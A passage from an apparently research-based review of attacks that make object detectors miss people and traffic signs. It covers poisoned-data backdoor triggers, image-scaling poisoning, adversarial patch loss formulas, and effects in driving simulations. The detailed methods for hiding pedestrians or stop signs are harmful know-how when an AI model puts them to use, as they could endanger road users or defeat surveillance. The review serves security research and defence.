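The trigger works only while the bear is in view. In the control video, the detector missed the wearer in 5 of 661 frames. In another video, the wearer turns through a full circle and CenterNet's rate is 100%, yet Ma and colleagues also report that the detectors found the wearer whenever the bear turned out of sight. Both can be true only if they left those frames out of the count, so the video doesn't show that the trigger works from every side.

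The team also tested whether the detectors were responding to this particular shirt. The detectors found people in red shirts with the same bear, although red had not appeared in training. With three other blue shirts with different pictures, the miss rates were 0.42%, 14.5% and 0%. Ma and colleagues attribute the 14.5% to the training set, which had no blue shirts with other pictures from which the detectors could learn the difference. The main experiments did not include a clean detector as a control, but ordinary misses are unlikely to explain much of the results because the detectors reliably found people in similar shirts.

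### Many frames, few videos

The 19 videos contain about 11,800 frames but last just over three minutes in total. In all 18 attack videos, the trigger hid the wearer from each of the three detectors in more than 82% of frames. This is good evidence that an ordinary shirt can hide people who were not in the detector's training data, in several places and at short range.

The result is much weaker evidence about how often the shirt would work elsewhere, because neighbouring video frames are nearly identical. If the trigger failed completely in 15% of all situations, a run of 18 videos without such a failure would still happen about once in 20 attempts (0.85^18 ≈ 0.05). This calculation also treats the videos as independent, but they come from about seven settings. If success depended mainly on the setting, a failure rate of 35% could go unnoticed just as easily (0.65^7 ≈ 0.05). The team also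 picked the settings, so they are not a random sample of the places where people meet cameras.

The distances in the T-shirt videos suit a surveillance camera better than a car. At 50 km/h, a car covers 10 metres in about 0.7 seconds, so misses from much farther away matter most for driving, and the videos don't show whether the detector would miss the pedestrian at that range.

### Three routes into the detector

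The one-stage detectors in the table learned the trigger from poisoned pictures alone. Ma and colleagues compared this method with two others, in which the attacker either runs the training or publishes a pretrained model that the victim then adapts. The averages below cover the 16 attack videos outside the canteen.

| Route | Detector | Average success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data only | YOLOv3 | 97.88 |
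| Poisoned data only | YOLOv4 | 98.64 |
| Poisoned data only | CenterNet | 98.95 |
| Poisoned data only | Faster R-CNN | 14.26 |
| Attacker runs the training | Faster R-CNN | 94.00 |
| Victim retrains a backdoored model | CenterNet | 78.54 |

Poisoned data had little effect on Faster R-CNN. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the region proposal network, which trains on a random sample of about 256 regions. A wearer without a box is one of many background regions, so the sample often leaves it out. Two videos at the car park entrance were exceptions, with rates of 89.16% and 80.75%, but a third video from the same place, with the same listed distance and light, had a rate of 5.21%. A study with only one video per place could therefore have found the attack either effective or ineffective.

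Chan and colleagues hid most people from Faster R-CNN, but they poisoned 20% of the training images and tested with exact digital copies of the trigger. Nobody has tried the T-shirt on Faster R-CNN at that poisoning rate, so it is unclear which difference matters, the poisoning rate or the digital trigger.

The random draw is no longer an obstacle when the attacker runs the training. Ma and colleagues made the region proposal network treat regions that closely matched the wearer as background. They also added a loss that pushes the network's features for a picture of the wearer towards those for the same picture with a plain block over the wearer. The average rose to 94.00% with the same number of poisoned pictures, and accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed.

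For the pretrained route, the team imagined a user who downloads the backdoored CenterNet and wants it to recognise elephants and stop signs too. They retrained it on PASCAL VOC and COCO images, including 89 examples of elephants and 69 of stop signs. The attack's average success rate fell from 98.95% to 78.54%.

The effect of retraining varied with the wearer's distance from the camera. In the four videos where the wearer stayed within 2 metres, the rate was 100% before and after retraining. In the other 12, the average fell from 98.6% to 71.4%, and the lowest rate was 52.56%. Retraining seems to have weakened the detector's response to a small or unclear bear but not to a large one. The four close videos were all indoors, so lighting could be part of the reason, but the corridor video was also indoors and its rate fell from 91.37% to 67.65%. A user who checked the retrained model only on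 distant people could underestimate how much of the backdoor remained.

### Correct annotations and hidden people

The missing boxes in the 502 poisoned pictures could reveal the attack. *TransCAB* (2022), which first appeared as MACAB and comes from largely the same group, describes a way to avoid this. The poisoned photograph shows no one in a blue shirt, and every annotation is correct. A person in one appears only after the training software shrinks the photograph.

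Detectors take small images, such as 416 × 416 pixels for YOLO, so the software shrinks larger photographs. A common method, linear interpolation, calculates each new pixel from at most four of the old ones. If it shrinks a photograph to a fifth of its width and height, each new pixel replaces a block of 25, and the software ignores at least 21 of them. An attacker who changes only the pixels the software uses can make the small image show something different while the large one looks almost the same.

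The attacker looks for the smallest change Δ that achieves this:

minimise ‖Δ‖² so that no pixel of scale(S + Δ) differs from T by more than ε

S is the harmless large photograph, T is the small image the attacker wants the detector to receive, and ε is the permitted difference. The change is easier to hide when the software shrinks the photograph more. At a ratio of five, the hidden person is very hard to notice, but at three a careful viewer can make out faint traces.

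The group makes S by taking a picture of the wearer in a scene and erasing the wearer with photo-editing software. The boxes around everything else are then correct in both versions, and only the wearer lacks one. When the group used unrelated photographs as S instead, the detector still learned to miss the wearer, but it also often missed other people and bicycles in the same frame.

The trials again used a real shirt and a camera in the scene, with 16 videos and 10,798 frames. Poisoning 20 of 14,041 pictures, or 0.14%, was enough to plant the trigger in YOLOv4, but the result depended heavily on which 20 were chosen. One random choice gave an average success rate of 94.26% and another gave 58.99%. The better set had more pictures of the wearer's front and covered the scenes more evenly. Three sets chosen by those criteria averaged 89.95%, 94.26% and 90.83%. The second average is identical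 to the better random set's, so it may be the same set and not a new test of the criteria. Results for individual videos also varied widely. One video had success rates of 51.93%, 93.99% and 65.02% across the three sets.

With a set of 20 pictures, the attack's success rate was 95.19% on YOLOv4 but only 36.08% on CenterNet. Success on CenterNet reached 98.34% when the group poisoned 0.5% of the data.

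*TransCAB* also complicates the argument of Dunnett and colleagues that disappearance is harder to plant through data than misclassification. On YOLOv4 and CenterNet, relabelling the wearer as a dining table took more poisoned pictures than making the wearer disappear. The *TransCAB* group explains that these detectors train on far more background regions than object regions, so many of the background examples contain the unboxed wearer. Dunnett and colleagues argue instead that the abundance of background overwhelms the signal. Both effects seem possible, and which is stronger may depend on how a detector samples its training regions. On Faster R-CNN, where poisoned data failed to hide the wearer in the other T-shirt trials, 20 pictures were enough for a misclassification rate of about 93%.

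The attacker must know the detector's input size and scaling method, and pictures made for one size may fail at another. Most users keep the default settings, so it is reasonable to assume the attacker knows them. But a user can destroy the hidden image by resizing each photograph to a random intermediate size before resizing it to the final one.

### From pasted squares to real traffic signs

The T-shirt pictures showed the real trigger on real people. It would be much easier for an attacker to paste a drawing of the trigger into existing photographs. Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) conclude in *On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors* that this usual form of digital poisoning does not produce effective attacks on detectors in the real world, although it works against image classifiers.

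Doan, Nguyen and colleagues tested triggers on traffic signs filmed from a moving car and on cars filmed from a drone. Their dataset description lists 44 videos with more than 32,000 frames, some of them without triggers for comparison. A phone on the dashboard filmed the signs from 10 to 60 metres away at 30 to 80 km/h, which is much closer to what a driving system sees than the T-shirt videos are. The sign triggers were flower stickers and sticky notes, with the notes placed high, low, in both positions or just outside the sign. The cars had stickers on the roof, and the drone filmed them from about 20 metres above.

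Doan and colleagues' own attack, Morphing, is the one that Dunnett and colleagues retested as Morph. It adds objects bearing images of the physical trigger to the training pictures. Doan and colleagues describe it as "remarkably successful". In their online demonstrations, *MORPHING backdoor attack method and in the wild test dataset* (2024), a trigger makes the detector miss six kinds of sign, including stop, give way and speed limit signs. Such demonstrations show that the effect can occur on a real road, but not how often it does.

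Dunnett and colleagues measured how often real triggers made detectors miss traffic signs. They ran the detectors from their digital tests on photographs that Doan and colleagues had taken of real signs with real blue notes. Each pair of figures in the table gives the percentage of signs missed with a digitally pasted trigger, then the percentage missed with a real one. Both are averages over high, low and double placement.

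| Attack | FCOS | Faster R-CNN | DINO | YOLOv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDet+ | 93.77 → 59.59 | 94.90 → 61.95 | 97.75 → 85.16 | 92.95 → 65.56 |
| UBA Box | 59.02 → 14.54 | 4.21 → 0.53 | 94.40 → 70.28 | 65.05 → 35.50 |
| UBA | 61.91 → 15.37 | 4.04 → 0.53 | 27.99 → 27.13 | 65.32 → 38.05 |
| Morph | 13.21 → 15.22 | 12.89 → 7.72 | 64.29 → 54.87 | 54.37 → 50.65 |

BadDet+ lost about a third of its success on FCOS and Faster R-CNN, but only about an eighth on DINO. An attack that hides 60% of signs is still serious, but a digital score of about 94% predicted that result poorly and could not have shown which detector would be most exposed on the road.

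Miss rates under the weaker attacks roughly indicate how many of these misses the trigger did not cause. Faster R-CNN with UBA missed only 0.53% of the photographed signs, so ordinary misses and occlusion can account for almost none of the 61.95% under BadDet+. The lowest rates in any of the tests were 12.48% for FCOS and 20.05% for YOLOv5, so it is less certain that the trigger caused their misses.

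Part of the drop may be due to differences in road and camera between the photographed signs and the training pictures, rather than to the real notes. Testing the same signs with a pasted square would separate the two causes, but Dunnett and colleagues do not report such a test.

Morph's success rate fell little between the two tests, and on FCOS it rose slightly. That is the result to hope for from an attack designed with physical triggers in mind, but its rates on FCOS and Faster R-CNN were already low in the first test. These low rates do not refute the original claim, because Dunnett and colleagues adapted Morph to hide any sign instead of one chosen class, which may have weakened it.

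The trigger's position on the sign mattered less than the move to real notes. Dunnett and colleagues also trained BadDet+ with squares in random positions and tested it on the same photographed signs. The rates were 62.25% for FCOS, 63.20% for Faster R-CNN and 68.80% for YOLOv5, all slightly higher than with matching fixed positions. Only DINO's rate fell, to 76.75%. An attacker therefore gains little from knowing beforehand exactly where on the sign the note will go.

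### Training for distance, angle and position

Some attackers try to make triggers work better in physical settings by showing the detector more varied triggers during training. Zhang and colleagues did this with generated pictures in their basketball trial. *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023) proposes a trigger that scales with the attacked object, as it would with distance, and adds the kinds of physical noise that most weaken the attack. It reports success in digital, virtual and real settings. Ma and colleagues, who describe its trigger as a T-shirt and its detector as YOLOv5, object that the filmed tests mainly show one person alone.

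Liu and colleagues measured how much a fixed trigger's success drops when its size or position changes. In a misclassification test, they trained DETR with a pasted patch 50 pixels wide. The attack succeeded in 87% of cases at that size, about 70% at 100 pixels and under 10% at 10 pixels. A patch looks a fifth as wide when the camera is five times farther away, so a trigger trained at one size could easily stop working when the camera moves a few metres.

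Position within the whole image was an even greater problem. For the two disappearance goals they tested, a conventional patch scored 96.66% and 99.55% when it appeared in the same place as in training, but only 16.15% and 9.72% when averaged over a grid of positions across the image. The sign experiments of Dunnett and colleagues did not have this problem because the trigger always moved with the object.

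Liu and colleagues' attack, DETOUR, uses photographs of a real mug from several angles. The attacker pastes a randomly chosen view into each poisoned training image at a random size and position, so that the detector learns to respond to the mug wherever it appears. For disappearance, the attacker poisons 70% of the training images. Across six attack goals, including misclassification and false objects, Liu and colleagues report a 70.81% improvement in the score averaged over positions.

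DETOUR's main tests use photographs of a mug pasted into COCO pictures, rather than photographs of scenes in which a mug stands near the objects to be hidden. The pasted mug keeps the light of its original photograph, whatever the light in the picture around it. DETOUR is therefore evidence that varied training can overcome changes of size, angle and position, but it provides little evidence about shadow, glare or blur.

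### Triggers that are not a pattern

A trigger need not be visible to an ordinary camera. Yin et al. (2024), in *Physical Backdoor*, used temperature as a trigger for detectors that work on thermal images. They tested it with a thermal camera at a traffic intersection and in a car park, and the highest success rate they report is 98.38%.

A trigger can also be a spatial relation between objects. In *CIS-BA* (Zhao, Lang and colleagues, 2025), the detector misses a person who is holding an umbrella overhead. The attacker defines this relation entirely through the annotated boxes. The top of the person's box must lie between the top and bottom of the umbrella's box, and both sides of the person's box must lie between the sides of the umbrella's. A script can find every such pair in an existing dataset, and the attacker then deletes the person's box and changes nothing else.

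In COCO, Zhao and colleagues found 1,779 suitable pictures, or 1.5% of the training images, containing 3,645 pairs. The attacker needs to control only the annotations, but the dataset must contain enough suitable pictures, because the attack stopped working when the poisoned share was 0.9% or less.

Zhao and colleagues tested YOLOv3 and YOLOv8 on nine videos that they filmed with a phone. In six of them, a person held an umbrella in a steady position while the light varied and the camera filmed from all sides, at distances of 1 to 17 metres. They report success rates above 98% for both disappearance and misclassification. An umbrella held overhead has an advantage over a bear on a shirt because it looks much the same from the front and the back.

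A detector could achieve these rates by ignoring anyone near an umbrella, without learning the intended relation. The other three videos address this by changing how people hold the umbrella, including positions that should not set off the attack, and by swapping the people and umbrellas. Success in these videos was above 95%. The nine videos contain 17,100 frames but last less than five minutes. They test a single relation, so they do not show that other pairs of objects would work as well. *Phantom* offers some support for the general idea, since it also uses interactions between objects as triggers, includes disappearance among its effects, and reports that the attack works in physical settings.

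An everyday trigger works without anyone bringing a special object to the scene, but the attacker can't stop strangers from setting it off. On a rainy day the detector could miss a large share of the pedestrians on a street, and an operator who tested it in the rain would probably notice.

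## Adversarial patches against unmodified detectors

An attacker who cannot access the training data or the training process can still make an object disappear by finding a pattern that an ordinary detector already handles badly. To do this, the attacker needs a working copy of a detector, ideally the one under attack. The attacker starts with a pattern of random noise, pastes it onto pictures of the object, and calculates how each pixel of the pattern should change to lower the object's score. The copy's weights stay fixed, and only the pattern is updated. After many such updates, the pattern becomes an adversarial patch.

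### The loss for a vanishing stop sign

The quantity that Eykholt and colleagues minimised to hide a stop sign from YOLO v2 is the highest stop-sign score anywhere in the picture:

J(x) = max P(s, b, "stop sign"), over all grid cells s and boxes b

Here x is a picture containing the altered sign, and P is the probability of "stop sign" that the detector gives to box b in cell s. J is the highest P among all 1,805 candidate boxes in the picture. If J is below the confidence threshold, every candidate is below it too, and the detector misses the sign.

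The average box score would be a poor substitute for the maximum. Suppose two boxes score 0.9 and 0.6 and the other 1,803 score zero. Reducing the 0.6 score to zero cuts the average by 40%, but the detector still returns the sign at 0.9. Minimising the maximum lowers the 0.9 score first, and lowers the other only once the two are equal. The drawback is that each optimisation step uses only one box per picture.

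The full objective has two more terms and an average over simulated views:

λ × roughness + printing error + average of J over random views

Roughness is the total difference between neighbouring pixels. Without this term, the patterns were pixelated and worked less well from a distance. The printing error penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce.

Eykholt and colleagues simulated random changes in the sign's position, size and perspective while searching for a pattern, because a pattern tuned to one view may not lower the detector's scores in another. As a car approaches a sign, the sign grows in the camera's image, changes shape with the viewing angle and moves into other grid cells, where other candidate boxes have to detect it.

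### The dispute over stop signs

In 2017 it was unclear whether any printed pattern could make a detector miss an object. A team including Eykholt and Evtimov had made posters and stickers that caused classifiers to misread stop signs. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the photographs and videos of those signs. Both detectors found every altered sign in the photographs, and in the videos they found the altered signs about as well as real ones. Lu and colleagues gave no detection rates, arguing that the effect was too strong to need significance tests.

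Lu and colleagues attributed the failure to differences between classifiers and detectors. The classifiers received a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, apparently cropped closely around the sign, which removes most of the effect of distance and angle. A detector has to locate the sign first, and its boxes rarely fit exactly, so the pattern reaches the classification step shifted and rescaled. The detector can also use the sign's surroundings. They claimed that nobody had yet produced a physical pattern that fooled a detector, but not that detectors were immune.

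Eykholt and colleagues produced such patterns the following year. They filmed a full-size poster and, separately, a real sign with two stickers, starting 30 feet (9 metres) away and moving closer until the sign left the picture. The table gives the share of frames in which each detector missed the sign.

| Detector | Poster, indoors | Stickers, indoors | Poster, outdoors | Stickers, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
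| YOLO v2 | 85.6% | 85.0% | 72.5% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN | 85.9% | 58.9% | 40.2% | 18.9% |

The two papers are compatible. The signs tested in 2017 had never been optimised against a detector. Eykholt and colleagues' first patterns stopped working when the sign moved within the picture, much as Lu and colleagues would have predicted, but simulating that movement during the search for a pattern solved enough of the problem for the attack to work.

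Each miss rate comes from a few seconds of video, between 209 and 249 frames. Eykholt and colleagues give no miss rate for an unaltered sign, so some of these misses may be ordinary ones. The Faster R-CNN row is also hard to compare with the YOLO row. They computed the patterns on YOLO v2, which they ran with a threshold of 0.1, while their copy of Faster R-CNN had a default of 0.8. At those thresholds, a sign scored at 0.5 would be a detection for YOLO and a miss for Faster R-CNN. The nearly equal results for the indoor poster therefore don't show that the pattern affected both detectors equally. With a common threshold, the transfer to Faster R-CNN would probably look weaker.

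### Hiding signs at longer range

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing isn't Believing*, extended the attack to 25 metres and to viewing angles of 60°, with stickers covering 20% to 25% of the sign. (They are not the team behind the umbrella trigger.) Their loss has a term for the network's hidden layers as well as its output:

loss = α × box confidence + β × class probability + c / D

D measures how far the detector's internal features for the altered sign differ from those for a clean one. Making c / D small requires a large D, so the search disrupts the features that indicate a sign before they reach the output. The search also places the sign only against realistic backgrounds, because detectors learn what usually surrounds an object. For YOLO v3 with the sign viewed straight on, realistic backgrounds raised the success rate from 31% to 53%, and the hidden-layer term D raised it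 to 60%.

The stickers worked better at 20 to 25 metres, where average success was 89%, than at 10 to 15 metres, where it was 70%. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the detector finding near signs more easily, so some of the distant misses would probably have happened without stickers. Success was also higher at a 60° angle (83%) than from straight ahead (60%). Ordinary misses are less likely to explain this difference, because YOLO v3 did not get much worse at detecting signs without stickers as the angle widened.

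### Hiding people

Because people vary in appearance more than stop signs do, Thys and colleagues optimised one patch over photographs of many people, pasting it at the centre of each person's box with random changes of size, rotation, brightness and contrast. The finished patch is a board about 40 centimetres square that a person holds in front of the body. It cut YOLOv2's recall to 26.46%, compared with 87.14% for random noise.

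That patch minimised the objectness score, the detector's estimate that a box contains anything. Minimising the product of objectness and class score left recall at 39.31%, and minimising the class score alone left it at 77.58%. The better single score to target seems to depend on the detector. In tests by Na and colleagues, it was objectness for YOLOv5 and the class score for Faster R-CNN, but lowering both together worked best in every case.

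Thys and colleagues also filmed a printed patch and reported that it generally worked "quite well" if the person held it in the right place, but they gave no counts. When Cheng and colleagues printed the same patch years later for their DePatch work, it rarely worked. They attribute this to the way the parts of a patch depend on each other. In a digital test, slight damage to the Thys patch undid much of the attack. Masking a tenth of the patch raised average precision for people from 32.87 to 51.47, and masking three tenths raised it to 74.72.

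DePatch addresses this by erasing random blocks of the patch during the search, which forces the remaining blocks to work without them. With the same masking, average precision rose only from 20.06 to 22.35 and then to 45.90. The printed DePatch poster succeeded in 80% of frames overall, compared with 13% for the Thys patch. At 4.5 metres, DePatch succeeded in 83% of frames and the Thys patch in none. These success rates include frames with misplaced boxes.

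### Patches of 2025 and 2026

Na and colleagues filmed five snacks and five kinds of fruit on a shelf in their mock-up shop, with YOLOv5 as the detector. Printed patches hid the snacks in 69.1% of frames and the fruit in 77.6%. Patches meant to make the detector report a product that was not there succeeded in 24.0% of frames for snacks and 44.6% for fruit. Patches meant to make it label one product as another succeeded in only about 10%.

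This is the reverse of what Chan and colleagues found with planted triggers, which produced false objects more easily than missing ones. A plausible explanation is that training can teach a detector to associate a small pattern with an object, whereas a patch has to raise the score of a chosen class from almost nothing using whatever the detector already responds to. That is harder than disrupting a correct detection. Many of the failed attempts to relabel a product also made it disappear.

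In April 2026, *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* introduced TriPatch, whose loss targets three stages of detection. One term lowers the average score of the confident "person" boxes, and another penalises boxes that are both confident and well placed. The third penalises overlap among the top-scoring boxes and is supposed to make non-maximum suppression delete more of them. It seems to do the opposite, because boxes that overlap less are less likely to be removed as duplicates. This term also includes the product of each pair's scores, so it may help by lowering those scores instead. The paper reports that removing any one of the three terms weakened the attack.

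TriPatch was tested physically only at very short range. Volunteers wore a 24 by 24 centimetre patch at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres from the camera, facing it or turned by 30°, with 20 trials in each position. Success rates were high, but the longest distance is about how far someone stands from a door camera, so the trials have little bearing on cars.

Newer attacks cover much more of the body. *VFACamou* (2026) prints its pattern on clothing and tests it outdoors across several poses and distances. Its reported success rates on eight detectors range from 40.32% for YOLOv3 to 95.60% for Mask R-CNN and FCOS.

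In the newest test, *MotionPatch* (November 2026), Wang, Long and colleagues rebuilt real street scenes as three-dimensional models from camera and laser-scanner recordings. They then added animated pedestrians who walk, run and pass behind obstacles, with lighting matched to the scene. The pattern covers the pedestrian's torso, sleeves and trousers. Minimising the loss lowers the score of the "person" box that best fits the pedestrian. A second term penalises any change in that loss between neighbouring frames. It treats the lower of the two values as fixed, so the optimisation concentrates on lowering the loss in frames where the detector briefly finds the person again.

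The pattern succeeded 84.95% of the time against YOLOv5s, a small version of YOLOv5, in scenes it was not optimised on. The rate fell to 59.83% without the animated movement and to 74.52% without the term for neighbouring frames. A patch optimised on a single pose evidently loses much of its effect when the wearer walks.

Wang and colleagues also filmed a person walking in the printed clothing. YOLOv5s missed the wearer in 92.5% of frames by day and 74.6% at night. Under the same conditions, it missed a person wearing the least effective older pattern they mention in only 5.9% of frames by day and 19.7% at night, so poor light and ordinary misses cannot explain most of the effect. This comparison used only YOLOv5s, the detector on which they computed the pattern.

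### Transfer to another detector

An attacker often does not know which detector the target system uses. Wang and colleagues tested the pattern made on YOLOv5s and six older patches against 15 other detectors in their rebuilt scenes. The table gives success rates in per cent for a selection of the results. The last column gives the lowest rate any patch had on that detector, which is a rough upper limit on how often the detector misses pedestrians for reasons other than the patch.

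| Detector | MotionPatch | Patch of Thys and colleagues | Least effective patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO26 | 80.91 | 46.29 | 30.88 |
| FCOS | 75.92 | 35.71 | 17.13 |
| Mask R-CNN | 65.18 | 26.73 | 9.32 |
| DETR | 63.92 | 25.56 | 13.19 |
| RT-DETR | 36.47 | 9.67 | 4.88 |
| Grounding DINO | 39.76 | 11.96 | 8.48 |
| Rex-Omni-3B | 29.32 | 8.38 | 3.23 |
| VisionReasoner-7B | 19.05 | 11.08 | 7.23 |

YOLO26 is the newest conventional detector in the table and the easiest to fool, so a recent design does not by itself protect a detector. YOLO26 descends from YOLOv5, which may help the pattern transfer. However, the last column suggests that YOLO26 may have missed many pedestrians anyway. With that column as the baseline, the pattern added about 50 points on YOLO26 and 51 on DETR, although the raw rates differ by 17 points.

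The pattern had much less effect on RT-DETR, a fast transformer detector, and on the last three detectors, which look for whatever a text prompt names. The DETR result shows that transformers as a group are not resistant. Wang and colleagues also report 68.96% for Faster R-CNN and 79.94% for Deformable DETR, another transformer. These two figures are unreliable evidence of transfer because the same numbers appear in their results for patterns tested on the detector each was made for.

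Other studies disagree about which detector is best to optimise on. Stickers that Zhao and colleagues made on Faster R-CNN succeeded in over 90% of indoor frames on almost all the other detectors, and in 58% to 78% of outdoor frames. Their YOLO v3 stickers mostly exceeded 50% indoors but were mostly below 20% outdoors, with one outdoor exception at 46%. Cheng and colleagues likewise found that a patch made on Faster R-CNN transferred to YOLO detectors better than one made on YOLOv2 transferred to Faster R-CNN. They suggest that R-CNN-family detectors are harder to evade because they consider more candidate boxes.

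Na and colleagues found that patches transferred only weakly from Faster R-CNN to YOLOv5. In digital tests, patches made on Faster R-CNN hid about 50% of snacks and 55% of fruit from YOLOv5, around 16 points more than random noise did. Patches made on YOLOv5 itself beat random noise by more than 55 points.

A detector's weakness can matter more than whether the patch was made for it. Cao and colleagues use a strict measure, counting an attack as successful only if at least one pedestrian has no box at all. By this measure, their patch made on YOLOv5 succeeded in 45.29% of pictures with YOLOv5, 35.07% with YOLOv4, and 61.05% with YOLOv3-tiny, a small, weak detector.

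TriPatch's results are consistent with this pattern, but the paper's text and the header of its results table differ on which detectors were attacked and which were used to make the patch. The text is more plausible, because if the header were right, a patch made on YOLOv2 would leave YOLOv4 with an mAP of 0.08, far below the 18.87 left by a patch made on YOLOv4 itself. If the text is right, Faster R-CNN kept an mAP of 28.40 against a patch made on Faster R-CNN and 32.21 to 44.25 against patches made on YOLO models.

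An attacker can also try to copy the target detector. Na and colleagues used the shop's detector to label a set of pictures, trained a second detector on those labels, and made patches using this copy. The patches hid 65.1% to 71.7% of snacks and 61.8% to 65.0% of fruit. However, the copy was a larger version of the same YOLOv5 design, so the gain over Faster R-CNN may come from the shared design as much as from the copied labels.

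The images can hinder a patch attack as much as the detector can. Most patches are optimized on images about 600 pixels wide in which people appear large. Driving images are 1,200 to 1,900 pixels wide, and pedestrians take up much less of the frame. Cao and colleagues imitated this by adding blank borders to half of their training images, and they also added overlap with the pedestrian to the loss. For patches made on YOLOv2, the two changes together raised the average attack success rate on seven driving datasets from 35.94% to 47.71%.

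### Patches and planted triggers compared

A patch attacker needs no access to the victim's supply chain. Several of the detectors in these experiments are free to download, so the attacker can search for a working patch entirely on their own copy before stepping in front of the camera. An attacker who plants a trigger must tamper before the victim deploys the detector, and the attack depends on that version staying in use. But this attacker sometimes needs no knowledge of the finished network. Poisoned pictures of the bear T-shirt were enough to plant the trigger in three different one-stage detectors.

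The search that produces an adversarial patch largely determines what the patch looks like, whereas a backdoor attacker can choose an ordinary T-shirt as the trigger. Attackers can constrain the search, as Zhao and colleagues did to make stickers in the shape of a butterfly and with letters on them, but the strongest recent patterns cover most of a person's clothes. A guard might notice such an outfit but would have no reason to notice the T-shirt. The camera's software might be no better than the guard at spotting either.

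An adversarial patch has some effect on many detectors, though usually less than on the one it was made for. A backdoor trigger has almost no effect on a detector that nobody has tampered with. The closest backdoor equivalent to a patch that transfers is poisoned data that several victims train on, and its success also varied greatly by detector, as with DINO and Faster R-CNN on traffic signs.

Further training on clean pictures weakened planted triggers such as the bear T-shirt but did not remove them. Training a new detector from scratch on clean data should remove them, because the association exists only in the tampered model. This may not stop an adversarial patch, because the weakness it exploits comes from ordinary training. None of these studies tested one patch before and after routine retraining of the same detector. The best available evidence that a patch could survive retraining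 is that patterns made on YOLOv5s still worked on detectors with different designs and separately trained weights.

Developers can include patches in the training images, which is called adversarial training. *PBCAT* (2025) develops this approach for detectors. Na and colleagues caution that such training often protects against particular patterns but struggles with unfamiliar ones. If the developer releases a hardened version, a patch attacker can obtain a copy and search for a new patch, whereas an attacker who has lost a backdoor has to get into the supply chain again.

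## Driving simulations: when a missed detection becomes a violation or a crash

In a driving system, several programs process the detector's boxes before they can affect the brakes. A tracker links boxes from successive frames into one moving object. A planner then chooses a path and speed that account for the tracked objects, and a controller turns the plan into steering and braking. A missed detection causes a crash only if the error gets through all these steps and lasts until it is too late for the car to stop. *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, lists typical ways to recover from such an error, including comparing several sensors, checking a map and filtering detections over time.

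A closed-loop simulation tests the whole chain, because the simulated car's own movements determine what its camera sees next.

### How a tracker bridges missed frames

*Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes the most common kind of tracker. The tracker estimates each object's position and velocity and uses them to predict the object's box in the next frame. If the detector returns a box that overlaps the prediction well enough, the tracker corrects its estimate. If no box matches, the tracker keeps the object and updates its position using its last known velocity.

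Two settings, H and R, control this memory. The tracker adds an object only after the detector has found it in H consecutive frames, and drops it only after R consecutive frames without a match. For a camera that records 30 frames per second, Jia and colleagues cite a recommendation of H = 6 and R = 60. With these settings, the tracker would keep a pedestrian in its output for two seconds after the last detection.

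Jia and colleagues conclude that an attack on the detector alone would need a success rate above 98%, since 59 misses in 60 frames are not enough. That threshold is only a rough guide. If a detector missed each frame independently with a probability of 59/60, it would miss every frame in a given stretch of 60 only 36% of the time. But misses in real video tend to cluster, so a detector with a much lower overall miss rate could still miss 60 frames in a row.

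Many systems also drop an undetected object sooner. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023; not the MotionPatch team) gives R as 6 frames for Baidu's Apollo driving system and 5 for another, Autoware.AI. If a detector has an independent 73% chance of missing a pedestrian in each frame, the chance that it misses the pedestrian in every frame of a given run is about 15% for six frames, but less than 1 in 100 million for 60.

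Once the tracker has dropped an object, the other setting, H, helps the attacker. With H = 4, as in Apollo, the detector has to find the pedestrian in four consecutive frames before the tracker adds them again. A detector that finds the pedestrian in 27% of frames succeeds in only about 0.5% of four-frame runs.

An attacker can also exploit the tracker's predictions. Jia and colleagues designed a patch that removes the true box and creates a similar one slightly to the side. The tracker matches the false box to the object's track, calculates a false velocity and moves the track away from the real object. On 20 driving clips, this worked almost every time if the patch fooled the detector for three consecutive frames, compared with at most 25% for an attack that only removed the box. The tests were digital, and success meant that the real object no longer matched any track when the attack stopped.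 With H = 6, the tracker would start tracking the object again after 0.2 seconds, so the result does not show that a car would crash.

Short gaps in detection can be dangerous even without an attacker. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) describes a simulated collision in which Apollo detected a pedestrian, then failed to detect them for a few frames and planned a new path without accounting for them. By the time Apollo detected the pedestrian again, it was too late to stop.

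### Stop-sign attacks in a simulated car

Wang and colleagues tested whether published stop-sign attacks make a car run the sign. They printed full-size signs for three attacks: RP2 (stickers by Eykholt and colleagues), SIB (stickers by Zhao and colleagues), and FTE (a 2022 attack). They filmed each sign at the roadside with a phone, from 45 metres down to 4 metres. They measured how often each detector found the sign in nine distance ranges, using at least 400 frames per range. The table gives some of these detection rates in per cent.

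| Distance (m) | YOLOv2, plain sign | YOLOv2, RP2 | YOLOv3, plain sign | YOLOv3, SIB | YOLOv5, plain sign | YOLOv5, FTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 | 100 | 58.2 | 100 | 93.7 | 100 | 91.2 |
| 5–10 | 100 | 90.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10–15 | 71.3 | 76.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 15–20 | 31.3 | 34.6 | 100 | 90.4 | 100 | 99.7 |
| 20–25 | 0 | 0.1 | 80.1 | 38.2 | 98.7 | 88.2 |
| 25–30 | 0 | 0 | 11.8 | 0 | 89.4 | 48.4 |
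| 30–35 | 0 | 0 | 6.7 | 0 | 52.3 | 3.9 |
| 35–40 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 25.3 | 0 |
| 40–45 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The study then used these rates in SVL, a driving simulator. The simulation started with a perfect detection of the sign in every frame, then randomly deleted detections at the rate measured for the car's distance from the sign. The remaining detections went to a tracker, a planner from Apollo and a speed controller of the kind used in OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. The car drove at 25, 30 and 35 mph (40, 48 and 56 km/h), with ten runs per setting from random starting positions. A run counted as a violation if the car crossed the stop line.

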